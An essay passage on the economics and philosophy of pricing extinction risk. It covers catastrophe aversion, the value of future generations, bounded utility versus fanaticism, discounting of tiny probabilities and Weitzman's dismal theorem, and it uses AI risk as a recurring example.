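A 1 per cent chance that eight billion people die has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of 80 million people, so multiplying by VSL gives both the same cost. Someone who would rather accept the 80 million certain deaths is averse to catastrophe and should put a higher price on the extinction risk.

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich review studies from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences that asked about such choices. They define catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of possible losses with the same average, and find more evidence against it than for it. In *Catastrophe aversion*, a report on industrial safety, Treich and Rheinberger (2016) frame the question as a choice between one major accident and many small ones that each kill one person.

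One respectable reason not to be averse to catastrophe is that spreading risk fairly tends to bunch deaths together. Suppose one person faces a 20 per cent risk of death and another faces none. It seems fairer to give each a 10 per cent risk, and the average number of deaths stays at 0.2. But if the two risks are independent, there is now a 1 per cent chance that both die, which was impossible before. Linnerooth reports a general result by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that anyone who prefers risks to be equal must also be willing to gamble on the number of deaths.

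This evidence counts against raising the price merely because many people would die at once, but it is weaker evidence about the death of everyone. After an industrial accident, however large, survivors can look after the injured and rebuild. A person might be indifferent between one big accident and many small ones and still care a great deal whether anyone is left.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested that possibility in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. In the American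 sample, fewer than a quarter of those who saw the plain version chose the difference between the second and third.

We would expect that result from people who only count deaths, since the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second. But it is also consistent with putting some extra weight on extinction. If badness is otherwise proportional to deaths, the second difference is greater only for someone who thinks the end of humanity adds at least 60 per cent to the badness of everyone dying. Most participants' answers are therefore consistent with any multiple of ordinary VSL from 1 up to about 1.6, but they are hard to reconcile with the tenfold increase in Weitzman's example, in which λ rises from 100 to 1,000.

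*How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. In five studies with about 2,100 people in the United States and China, participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but regarded it as one important issue among several. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and participants thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority.

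The answers in the 2019 study changed easily with the scenario, however. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, nearly half of the participants judged the step to extinction to be the greater one. About three quarters did when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and far better future. People seem to think mainly about the victims, whom VSL already counts, unless something prompts them to value humanity's future. Wage data cannot put a price on that future, because no worker has ever given it up for higher pay.

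## Future generations and whether their total value is bounded

Much of the debate about humanity's future goes back to a comparison that Parfit published in 1984 and Thorstad retells in *High risk, low reward*. One war kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and the survivors need centuries to recover. Another war kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, although it kills only about 1 per cent more people, because it also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing.

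If Parfit is right, the price that people put on their own lives covers only a small part of the loss from extinction. A bound can then answer the dismal theorem only if the total value of future lives also has a limit.

### A cap on each life but not on their number

The bounds that Nordhaus and Millner proposed limit how much one person's consumption can matter, but not how many people there can be. With η = 2 and a year of life worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, Weitzman's function never values a year of life at more than 5.5, however rich people become. Economic growth can therefore add at most 22 per cent to the value of each future life. But a thousand such lives are worth a thousand times as much as one, so the total value is unbounded if the population is unbounded. Menger's recipe for a game with infinite expected value then works with lives in place of money. The game creates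 2^n lives with probability 2^(−n).

The number of future people could be very large. If the population stays at eight billion and people live for 80 years, there are 100 million births a year. The Earth should remain habitable for roughly another 500 million years, so 5 × 10^16 more people could be born, or about six million for each person alive today.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes a much higher estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a civilization spread across the stars could support at least 10^52 digital lives. Bostrom gave this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, but still concluded that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs give 10^30 expected lives, ten billion times more than he stated. Even an error of this size doesn't change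 his conclusion, because the number of possible people determines it so completely.

### How a constant risk makes the expected future finite

Future people count only if humanity survives long enough for them to be born. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every year. The probability of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t, so the expected number of future years is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

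The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Humanity's expected future is then 999 years, or about 100 billion lives at today's population. A discount rate also bounds the total. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the whole future is worth about 100 years.

Weitzman left open how many times worse the end of humanity would be than the death of everyone now alive, and this calculation gives a figure. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption, a thousand years of humanity are worth 4,500 years' consumption for each person now alive. That is 25 times the 180 years' consumption at which people value their own lives. With λ at 4,500, Weitzman's formula implies that society should give up 82 per cent of its consumption for ten years to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction,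 compared with 15 per cent when λ is 180.

Shulman and Thornley call this kind of result overshooting, because voters would not accept such a sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley would base the main budget on living people's interests and add projects for the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, when citizens are willing to pay for them.

The finite sum is fragile. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the same discounting from a model of families. Individual deaths do not shorten a family line as long as births replace them, but extinction ends every line at once, so only the extinction risk M makes the future count for less. If the population grows at a rate n, the expected total is finite only when

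(1 − M)(1 + n) < 1.

With M at 0.1 per cent, population growth even slightly above 0.1 per cent a year makes the total value of future generations infinite. Growiec and Prettner expect that other reasons for discounting would usually prevent this.

Uncertainty about the extinction risk also lengthens the expected future. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be right, the expected future is 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Using the average of the two rates would give only about 1,800 years. The lower rate has more effect on the expected length because almost all the very long futures occur if that rate is right.

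If r were equally likely to take any value between zero and 0.2 per cent, its average would still be 0.1 per cent, but the expected length of the future would be infinite, because 1/r grows without limit as r approaches zero. The dismal theorem works in the same way, except that the unknown quantity is a spread rather than a risk. A physical limit helps more here than it did with the dismal theorem. If humanity cannot outlast the habitable Earth, the expected length falls to about 7,200 years. But anyone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of reaching that limit must expect at least 25 million years.

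### Whether high background risk makes prevention less valuable

It seems natural that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. Thorstad argues that the opposite is often true. He starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. The benefit is therefore

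fr × v/r = fv.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, however high that risk is, because a higher risk also makes later centuries less likely to happen. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth half a century when the risk is 2 per cent per century, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

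Thorstad then considers two assumptions more favourable to prevention. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20 per cent. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, starting from 20 per cent, is worth just over half the value of the present century.

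Prevention becomes far more valuable if the danger is temporary, an idea Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan's "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text says 160, but his table and formula give that figure for a later risk of 0.01 per cent.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, the value drops to 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably not survive that long anyway.

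Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Some philosophers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, which eventually drives the risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas people who fear AI or engineered diseases think the source is technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a system that could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them toward it.

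Growiec and Prettner similarly find that people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it.

A critic of Thorstad replies in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that these models do not fit the risk from AI. Asteroids and nuclear weapons threaten humanity for as long as they exist, so the chance of disaster accumulates. The arrival of superintelligent AI may instead be a single transition that humanity either survives or does not. It may also never happen, but that uncertainty does not recur every year.

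This reply seems correct, and it changes the value of removing AI risk. Suppose AI poses a one-off risk of 10 per cent, after which the yearly risk from everything else is 0.1 per cent, giving an expected future of 1,000 years. Removing the AI risk is then worth 10 per cent of that, or 100 years. If the AI risk is 20 per cent, removing it is worth 200 years. The value of making AI safe therefore rises with the estimated risk from AI and falls with the estimated risk from everything else. The reply fails if each new generation of AI systems brings the danger back, and the critic accepts that some risk might persist after the transition.

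The critic also suggests that a benign superintelligence could permanently suppress the other dangers, and puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the critic said it was a subjective judgement. Thorstad mentions that AI could end the time of perils but leaves the possibility aside as too difficult to assess in a paper. This is a large omission for AI risk, because even a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving as long as the Earth is habitable would bring humanity's expected future to 2.5 million years.

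### Giving no weight to people who would not otherwise exist

A simpler way to keep the total finite is to exclude future generations. On one view in population ethics, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The people whom extinction prevents never exist, so their absence is bad for no one. Parfit's second war is then worse than his first only because it also kills the remaining 1 per cent.

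The view counts some people who are not yet born. If AI caused a catastrophe in twenty years, children born in the meantime would exist whether or not anyone prevented the catastrophe, so their deaths would count.

The main weakness of giving possible people no weight is that the view seems to prove too much, since it implies that there is nothing wrong with creating someone whose life will contain only suffering. Parfit raised another difficulty. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. A policy that ruined the climate two centuries from now would leave nobody worse off, because the people living then would never have been born without it. Many defenders respond by giving weight to bad lives but not to good ones, which avoids the first problem but looks ad hoc.

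Giving possible people less weight than living people does not bound the total. If they get a tenth of the weight, a thousand-year future still raises λ from 180 to about 610 years' consumption, and a tenth of an unlimited total is still unlimited. Critical-level utilitarianism, which counts only the welfare above a fixed positive level, also reduces the total without capping it. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, notes that even views that count only existing people can allow unlimited value, since in principle one person could live happily for an unlimited time.

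### The devil's tickets

Someone who counts future people can still hold that their total value has an upper limit. This differs from the lower limit that Nordhaus wanted to put on utility. The loss from extinction is the good that future lives would have contained, so an upper limit on that good also limits the loss.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that both accepting and rejecting such a ceiling have unwelcome consequences. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years of life but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

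The argument has three steps:

1. Each exchange is an improvement, since it multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent.
2. If one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
3. It follows that the last ticket is better than the first.

The same reasoning works for any sure payoff and any final probability above zero. Anyone who accepts both premises must therefore accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. This is the view that for every sure good, however great, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better.

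Anyone who rejects the first premise must accept that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Rejecting the second premise means giving up transitivity, an option they do not explore in depth.

Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value must accept either timidity or fanaticism, because timidity is equivalent to an upper bound on value and fanaticism to the absence of one. The dying person should therefore keep accepting the devil's offers unless the value of N lives is bounded, in which case the offers stop being attractive once the payoff is close to the bound.

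### Testing a ceiling on the value of all lives

Let the value of N future lives be

V(N) = N/(N + K),

where K is a trillion. The first trillion lives have a value of 0.5, 99 trillion have a value of 0.99, and no number reaches 1. Going from 99 trillion lives to Bostrom's 10^52 adds 0.01, about as much as the first ten billion lives do. Someone who accepts this function has to be nearly indifferent to almost everyone who might ever exist.

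The ranking of two policies can also depend on people whom neither policy affects. Suppose a society can either create 1.5 trillion good lives for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating 20 trillion. If nobody else exists, the sure option has a value of 0.6 and the gamble has an expected value of about 0.095. Now suppose that 99 trillion people live in distant galaxies. The sure option then adds about 0.00015 to the value of the universe, and the gamble adds about 0.00017 on average, so the gamble is better. To choose well, the society would have to know how many people live in other galaxies.

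The exponential function V(N) = 1 − e^(−N/K) gives the same ranking in both cases, because a fixed distant population shrinks every difference in value by the same factor. But it fails a harder test from Beckstead and Thomas, in which the distant people may not exist. The next table shows a version in which n people live in another galaxy with probability p. One option has a tiny probability q of adding n lives nearby, but only if the other galaxy is empty. The other adds a much larger number of lives, M, whenever the distant people exist.

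| Option | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | n | 0 | 0 |
| Add n lives | n | n | 0 |
| Add M lives | n + M | 0 | 0 |

Suppose M is a trillion times n, and p, the probability of adding M lives, is a trillion times q, the probability of adding n. If n is at least 28 times K, adding n lives still has the higher expected value under the exponential function, because the M lives would be added to a universe whose value is already close to the ceiling.

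One response is to count only the lives that a choice can affect. Beckstead and Thomas note that other philosophers have found problems with this approach, and that some of the difficulty would remain because unaffected people can also live nearby.

Even when total value has a ceiling, an unlikely possibility can dominate a decision. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost certain that humanity's past was as good as the present, but they can't exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Giving everyone alive a small benefit may then be worth less than giving a few people the same benefit only if the conspiracy was real, because extra benefits add very little value in a universe that is already good.

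### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks these problems are serious enough that fanaticism is the better choice. In his main example, a donor has $2,000 to give. Giving it to a malaria charity would certainly save one life. Giving it to research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Under expected value theory, the donor should fund the research even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this seems intuitively wrong to him, but he doubts that intuitions about such numbers are reliable. He cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

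In one argument, he points out that anyone who rejects fanaticism prefers some sure payoff to a tiny chance of a larger one, however large. If the same chance of a large enough payoff would beat a smaller sure payoff, then multiplying all the payoffs by the same number can reverse the choice. Otherwise, there must be two almost equal probabilities such that a negligible payoff at the slightly higher probability beats an astronomical payoff at the lower one.

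The function N/(N + K) is an example of the first kind. It ranks a certain 1.5 trillion lives above a 10 per cent chance of 20 trillion, but ranks a certain 1.5 billion below a 10 per cent chance of 20 billion. This reversal seems less absurd than Wilkinson suggests, since a person can sensibly bet a dollar at odds at which they would refuse to bet their house. But this argument is weaker for lives than for money, because the trillionth person's life is as good for that person as the first person's life is for the first person.

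Wilkinson's other main argument adapts an old objection in population ethics, that the right decision today should not depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. If total value is bounded, the right decision does depend on this, just as it depends on what happens in distant galaxies. Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism causes problems even for someone who avoids that dependence.

Suppose this person would not choose the tiny chance if they knew exactly how good the past was. If their uncertainty about the past has sufficiently fat tails, adding the past's uncertain value to both options can make the risky one at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. They then have to prefer the risky option, even though they know that learning exactly how good the past was, whatever the answer, would remove that preference.

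Wilkinson's example uses a Cauchy distribution, which Millner also used to test his utility function. A critic could deny that anyone's uncertainty about ancient history is that extreme in both the good and the bad direction. Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have raised other objections, and Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the argument's premises can be defended.

Fanaticism has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas use it to construct a version of the St Petersburg game that is better than each of its own possible outcomes. Whatever a player wins, they would rather trade it for another ticket to the same game. A fanatic also has to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. That violates the continuity axiom, just as treating an asteroid impact as infinitely bad does, so accepting fanaticism brings back the problem that a bound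 was supposed to solve.

Eric Schwitzgebel, responding to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), concludes that people can stop using decision theory when enormous values make it break down. Most people would treat the devil's offers this way. The approach is less helpful for choosing between policies, because it does not specify how large the values have to be before the theory breaks down.

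### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to resist fanaticism is to leave value unbounded but ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting.

The simplest form of the rule does not work because any outcome described in enough detail has a very small probability. A ten-year extension of someone's life could count as one likely outcome or as millions of negligible ones. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, tail discounting, which disregards the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. This version still changes abruptly at the threshold. Under tail discounting, saving one life with a probability just above the threshold is better than saving 10^80 lives with a probability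 just below it.

The threshold also has to be low enough to allow ordinary precautions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that people can affect the distant future with probabilities well above one in a million.

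For extinction, it matters more which probability the rule applies to. Tarsney distinguishes a small probability from a small difference between two larger ones. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent and a policy lowers it very slightly. Survival and extinction are both too likely for tail discounting to disregard, so it gives the policy the same value as ordinary expected value theory. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, also argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine the case for focusing on the far future.

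A government could instead disregard any policy that has only a tiny chance of making a difference. But then its decision would depend on how it divides up its spending. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme breaks even if it has about a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a disaster. If it had that chance and the government ignored chances below one in 100,000, the government would approve the programme as a whole but reject each thousandth of it when judged separately.

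Tarsney proves that this rule also leads to a cycle. Suppose a society always accepts an additional one in a million risk of extinction for the same small improvement in every outcome. After a million such steps, extinction is certain. If survival is sufficiently better than extinction, the society ends up far worse off than it started, although it judged every step to be an improvement. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues along related lines against ignoring small probabilities. According to Tarsney, that view can avoid fanaticism only by accepting cycles of this kind. He thinks it may be best to let rational people leave some of these choices unranked.

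### One per cent and one in a billion

The table shows how much depends on future people at two levels of AI risk. It uses Weitzman's formula with η = 2, a constant population and a year of life worth 4.5 years' consumption. The one-in-a-billion column gives the total payment per person, based on American consumption of $56,000 a year.

| Lives counted | To remove a 1% risk, share of consumption for ten years | To remove a one in a billion risk |
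|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 15% | 1 cent |
| An expected 1,000 years | 82% | 25 cents |
| An expected 5,500 years | 96% | $1.40 |
| A certain 500 million years | More than 99.9% | About $100,000 |

If the risk is 1 per cent, people who disagree about future generations can still agree to spend much more on safety than governments do now, provided that the spending works. They would still disagree about how much sacrifice is too much and whether to build things like refuges. Discounting small probabilities would not affect a 1 per cent risk, because any threshold low enough to justify wearing seat belts is far below 1 per cent.

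If the risk of extinction is one in a billion, the value of removing it depends almost entirely on how future lives are counted. If only people now alive count, removing the risk is worth about $3 million to the whole United States. If future generations count too, a long enough future could justify giving up a large part of national income. A ceiling on the total value of future lives would prevent that, but the amount worth paying would then be proportional to the ceiling, as Weitzman said of λ. For example, if all future lives together are worth at most a thousand times as much as the lives of people now alive, removing the risk is worth up to about $10 a person.

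Tail discounting might not exclude the risk from AI even if its threshold is above one in a billion. If nuclear war and pandemics already bring the chance of extinction to 1 per cent, AI adds a billionth to the probability of an outcome that is too likely to be ignored, so tail discounting counts the addition in full.

A ceiling can also make a tiny risk more important relative to other ways of helping people. Suppose humanity will have 99 trillion future lives unless a one in a billion catastrophe occurs. If the value of N lives is simply N, removing the risk is worth as much as adding 99,000 lives for certain. If their value is N/(N + K), with K at a trillion, removing the risk is worth about 9.9 million certain lives, because those added lives would almost surely join a world already near the ceiling. Tarsney gives the general argument, which applies when the same ceiling covers both the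 future at risk and the sure benefit. If a government values its citizens' present consumption separately, the ceiling limits what it will sacrifice for the future, as the defenders of bounded utility intended.

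## Whether extinction is the extreme case of lost consumption

Weitzman and his critics measured a catastrophe by how far consumption falls, which makes extinction look like the end point of a very deep economic depression. A model can represent extinction that way, with everyone alive and consuming nothing. It can also treat everyone as dead and give death a utility of zero, or set the population to zero and assign a value to an empty world.

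Millner notes that if extinction means zero consumption and relative risk aversion (η) is 1 or more, any positive probability of extinction makes the expected loss infinite, even without a fat tail. The argument requires η to be at least 1 only near zero consumption, not at ordinary incomes.

If death has a utility of zero, a probability q of extinction causes an expected loss of q times the utility of living, which is already finite. Growiec and Prettner use this method, valuing a future that begins with that risk at (1 − q) times the value of the safe future. If people value their lives at 180 years' consumption, a 1 per cent risk is as bad for each of them as losing 1.8 years' consumption. The same risk is infinitely bad if extinction is instead treated as consumption falling to zero, with utility falling without limit.

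### Death compared with extreme poverty

Deaths and lost consumption can occur separately. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 4 to 5 per cent of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on the survivors' consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, use the value of a statistical life to put both kinds of loss on one scale.

The CRRA curve cannot determine how bad death is, so that has to come from other evidence. With η = 2, utility is −1 at today's consumption, so assigning death a utility of zero would make it an improvement. A loss of one unit would be too small, because a 75 per cent cut in consumption lowers utility from −1 to −4, a loss of three units, and most people would much rather accept that cut than die. Martin and Pindyck take the value of a life to be seven times lifetime consumption, somewhat above the 4.5 implied by the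 figures for Jones's model. With η = 2, death is then as bad as losing seven eighths of one's consumption.

The next table applies their formulas to catastrophes of different sizes. It gives the average loss per person, in multiples of normal consumption.

| Share lost | That share of people dies | Everyone survives but loses that share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1 |
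| 86% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 6.9 | 99 |
| 100% | 7 | Infinite |

Martin and Pindyck designed the model for pandemics, and in the model a pandemic's deaths are much worse than an equal percentage loss of consumption. The order reverses near the bottom of the table, where leaving everyone alive on 1 per cent of normal consumption is about fourteen times as bad as killing everyone. On this scale extinction is a large but limited loss, and the extreme case is people living with no consumption at all, which is impossible.

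Other models exclude such lives. Weitzman treats anyone below his death floor as dead. Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption stays above subsistence while people are alive, because otherwise people would be better off dead, with a utility of zero. Both assumptions make death the worst possible outcome and the loss from it finite.

### What an empty world is worth

Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero without changing the number of people. He argues that Weitzman's formula makes sense for a changing population only if it measures the average utility of whoever is alive. This is average utilitarianism, which is undefined after extinction because nobody is left to average over. Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by adding up average utility period by period and stopping when humanity dies out, so later periods count as zero.

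The resulting loss is finite, but the number of deaths short of extinction doesn't matter. Parfit's first war, which kills 99 per cent of humanity, causes no loss on this view once the survivors are as well off as people were before. Growiec and Prettner also allow intermediate views, which multiply average utility by N^ν, where N is the population and ν lies between 0 and 1. The same war removes 90 per cent of the value of a period if ν is one half, and 99 per cent if ν is 1, which is total utilitarianism.

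Millner rejects average utilitarianism because its ranking of two policies can be reversed by counting people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose the first policy leaves a single person with a utility of 5 and the second leaves two people with 4 each. The first has the higher average. Now add a stranger whose utility is 0 under either policy. The averages become 2.5 and 2.67, so the second policy ranks higher.

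Total utilitarianism avoids this problem by adding up everyone's utility, so an empty world is worth zero. The comparison with survival then depends on where the zero of the utility scale lies. Wage data do not fully settle that, because they measure how much better living is than dying. To value an empty world, one also has to assume that never being born is equivalent to being dead. Martin and Pindyck decline to make this kind of judgement, and say that their model cannot show whether faster population growth would be good or bad.

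Millner's objection to total utilitarianism is Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very well off. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which values a population at

N(Ū − α),

where Ū is average utility and α is a fixed positive level. An empty world is again worth zero. But a population whose average utility lies between zero and α has a negative value, so extinction ranks above its survival even though its members' lives are worth living.

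The table shows where this happens if η = 2 and a year of life at today's consumption is worth 4.5 times that consumption, so that utility is 5.5 − 1/c.

| Critical level α | Value of a year of life today | Consumption below which extinction ranks above survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total utilitarianism) | 4.5 | 18% of today's |
| 1 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40% |

Raising the critical level makes extinction less bad and widens the range of futures that are worse than extinction. Like Jones's utility function, the percentages are fitted to American consumption, so they should not be taken as judgements of real lives.

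Millner accepts a related drawback. His view can rank a small population with lives not worth living above a large one with lives that are. He defends this by suggesting that the human species may have value in itself, so it could be right to keep a small population going even if its members are unhappy. But his formula does not include such a value. It gives any population with an average below α a score less than zero, so it ranks extinction above keeping the unhappy population alive.

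These comparisons also cover only one period, so they leave out recovery, which is possible only if some people survive. With α at 1, a year of life at a tenth of today's consumption is worth −5.5 and a year at today's level is worth 3.5. A population of constant size that spends a century at the lower level needs about 160 years at today's level to make up for it. Someone who expects a long recovery can therefore prefer survival even when the first generations of survivors fall well below the critical level.

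### When falling numbers keep the loss finite

Population change also affects the dismal theorem directly, because very poor societies cannot keep many people alive. Suppose that utility behaves like −c^(1−η) as consumption c approaches zero, and that population shrinks like c^θ. Total utility among the survivors then behaves like −c^(θ+1−η). Millner's condition for expected welfare to be finite is

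θ > η − 1.

With η = 2, population has to fall proportionally faster than consumption. The next table shows the survivors' total utility for three values of θ, using the same utility function and no critical level. Today's total is 4.5.

| Consumption left | θ = ½ | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.4 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| 1% | −9.5 | −0.95 | −0.01 |
| 0.01% | −100 | −1.0 | −0.0001 |

When θ is one half, a tenth of the population is alive at 1 per cent of today's consumption, and the total falls without limit. When θ is 2, only one person in 10,000 is alive at that level, and the total rises back toward zero as the last survivors die. Millner thinks population would probably fall exponentially, which always satisfies the condition. But he says only a bounded utility function guarantees a finite answer for every possible risk.

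This is a good reply to the theorem when a catastrophe kills people by making them poor. On total and critical-level views, people who die drop out of the sum before their utility can fall without limit, so an economist can keep CRRA utility and still get a finite loss. But θ describes deaths from poverty. If an AI system killed well-fed, prosperous people, θ would not affect the loss, which would be the value of the lives they would otherwise have had.

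### An extra unit that nobody receives

The theorem's infinite price applies only to the first sure unit of future consumption, and little follows from it about how much to spend in total. Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, illustrates this with a lottery in which consumption a century from now has a 5 per cent chance of being zero and otherwise equals today's. With η = 2, the best amount to carry into the future is only 13 per cent of present consumption if people discount future utility by 1 per cent a year, and 22 per cent if they do not discount it at all.

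Even a tiny probability of zero consumption makes the price of the first unit transferred infinite, but the best total transfer shrinks as the probability falls. Without discounting, Karp's formula gives a transfer of about 13 per cent of consumption when the probability is 1 per cent, and about 0.6 per cent when it is one in a million.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, add that a planner has to consider how the return on an investment varies with the need for it. If R is what a unit invested today yields in a given future, its value is

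βE[U′(c)R]/U′(1).

A high marginal utility adds to an investment's expected value only in futures where the investment yields something to consume. In Karp's lottery it always does, because people are alive to consume what earlier generations stored. After extinction, R is zero because nobody is left to receive the extra unit.

McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, makes the same point with an asteroid that is certain to kill everyone. It would be foolish to buy insurance for the generation living after the impact, because there would be no such generation, and the policy would be worth nothing. (McKitrick's main argument, that Weitzman uses a logarithm as a poor approximation to percentage changes, is less convincing. Weitzman defines his variable as the logarithm of consumption, so there is no approximation.)

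For this reason, Pindyck's proposed cap on marginal utility makes little difference when the catastrophe is extinction. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies and consumption otherwise stays at today's level. Marginal utility is 1 if people survive and 0 if they die, because the dead have no use for consumption, so E[M] is 0.99β. The risk slightly lowers the price of future consumption. A cap of 5 or 500 changes neither that price nor the expected loss of 1.8 years' consumption. In Weitzman's 2009 version, where marginal utility stays at its maximum below the death floor, a 1 per cent chance of death adds about 100 to E[M] if λ is 100, and nearly all of the resulting price is for consumption that would go to the dead.

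If a model represents extinction as zero consumption, a cap on marginal utility also limits the total utility lost, which cannot exceed the cap multiplied by the consumption lost. This limit follows only because the model treats dead people as if they were living people with nothing to consume.

Millner's rejoinder, that no one can guarantee a transfer to the future, takes a precise form for climate policy. He assumes that the probability density of warming by T degrees falls like T^(−g), that consumption falls like T^(−γ), and that more spending may raise g. Expected utility is finite only if

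g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

If no amount of spending raises g enough, the expected loss is infinite at every level of spending. If spending above some threshold does raise it enough, the best policy is to spend at least that much. Millner considers a g of 2, which comes from a simple model of climate feedbacks. For that g, and with the γ of 2 in Nordhaus's climate model, expected utility is finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper estimate of damages, a γ of 6.7, η must be below 1.15.

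Millner is right that no such transfer is certain, and this applies to AI too. Safety research might lower the probability of extinction, but it cannot store consumption for people who will not exist. Whether the infinity returns depends on how the model represents extinction. If extinction means zero consumption and η is 1 or more, every policy that leaves some risk has an expected utility of minus infinity. If extinction means death with a utility of zero, expected utility is finite at every level of spending, and halving the risk halves the expected loss. Millner's rejoinder therefore brings back the infinity for extinction only in a model where people stay alive with zero consumption, which he calls absurd.

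### Why the size of the bound matters more

Treating extinction as a single event removes the infinity, but it also removes one advantage of bounding utility. In the example with probabilities of 2^(−n), a very bad guess about the lower limit on utility changed the result little. The guess matters much more when the limit itself has a definite probability. If the limit is −B, a 1 per cent chance of reaching it lowers expected utility by about 0.01B, so a thousandfold error in B produces a thousandfold error in the expected loss.

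| Bound B | Expected loss, thinning tail | Cost of a 1% chance of the bottom | Cost of a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 21 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 31 | 10 million | 1,000 |

Worse outcomes are less likely in a thinning tail, but the probability of extinction does not fall when someone judges extinction to be worse than they had thought.

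Weitzman complained that a bound replaces infinity with an arbitrary number. The complaint is stronger for extinction than for the smoothly declining risks he modelled. If we count an expected thousand years of humanity rather than only the lives of people now alive, the bound B is 25 times as large, and so is the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk. We could not determine which value of B to use by collecting more economic data.

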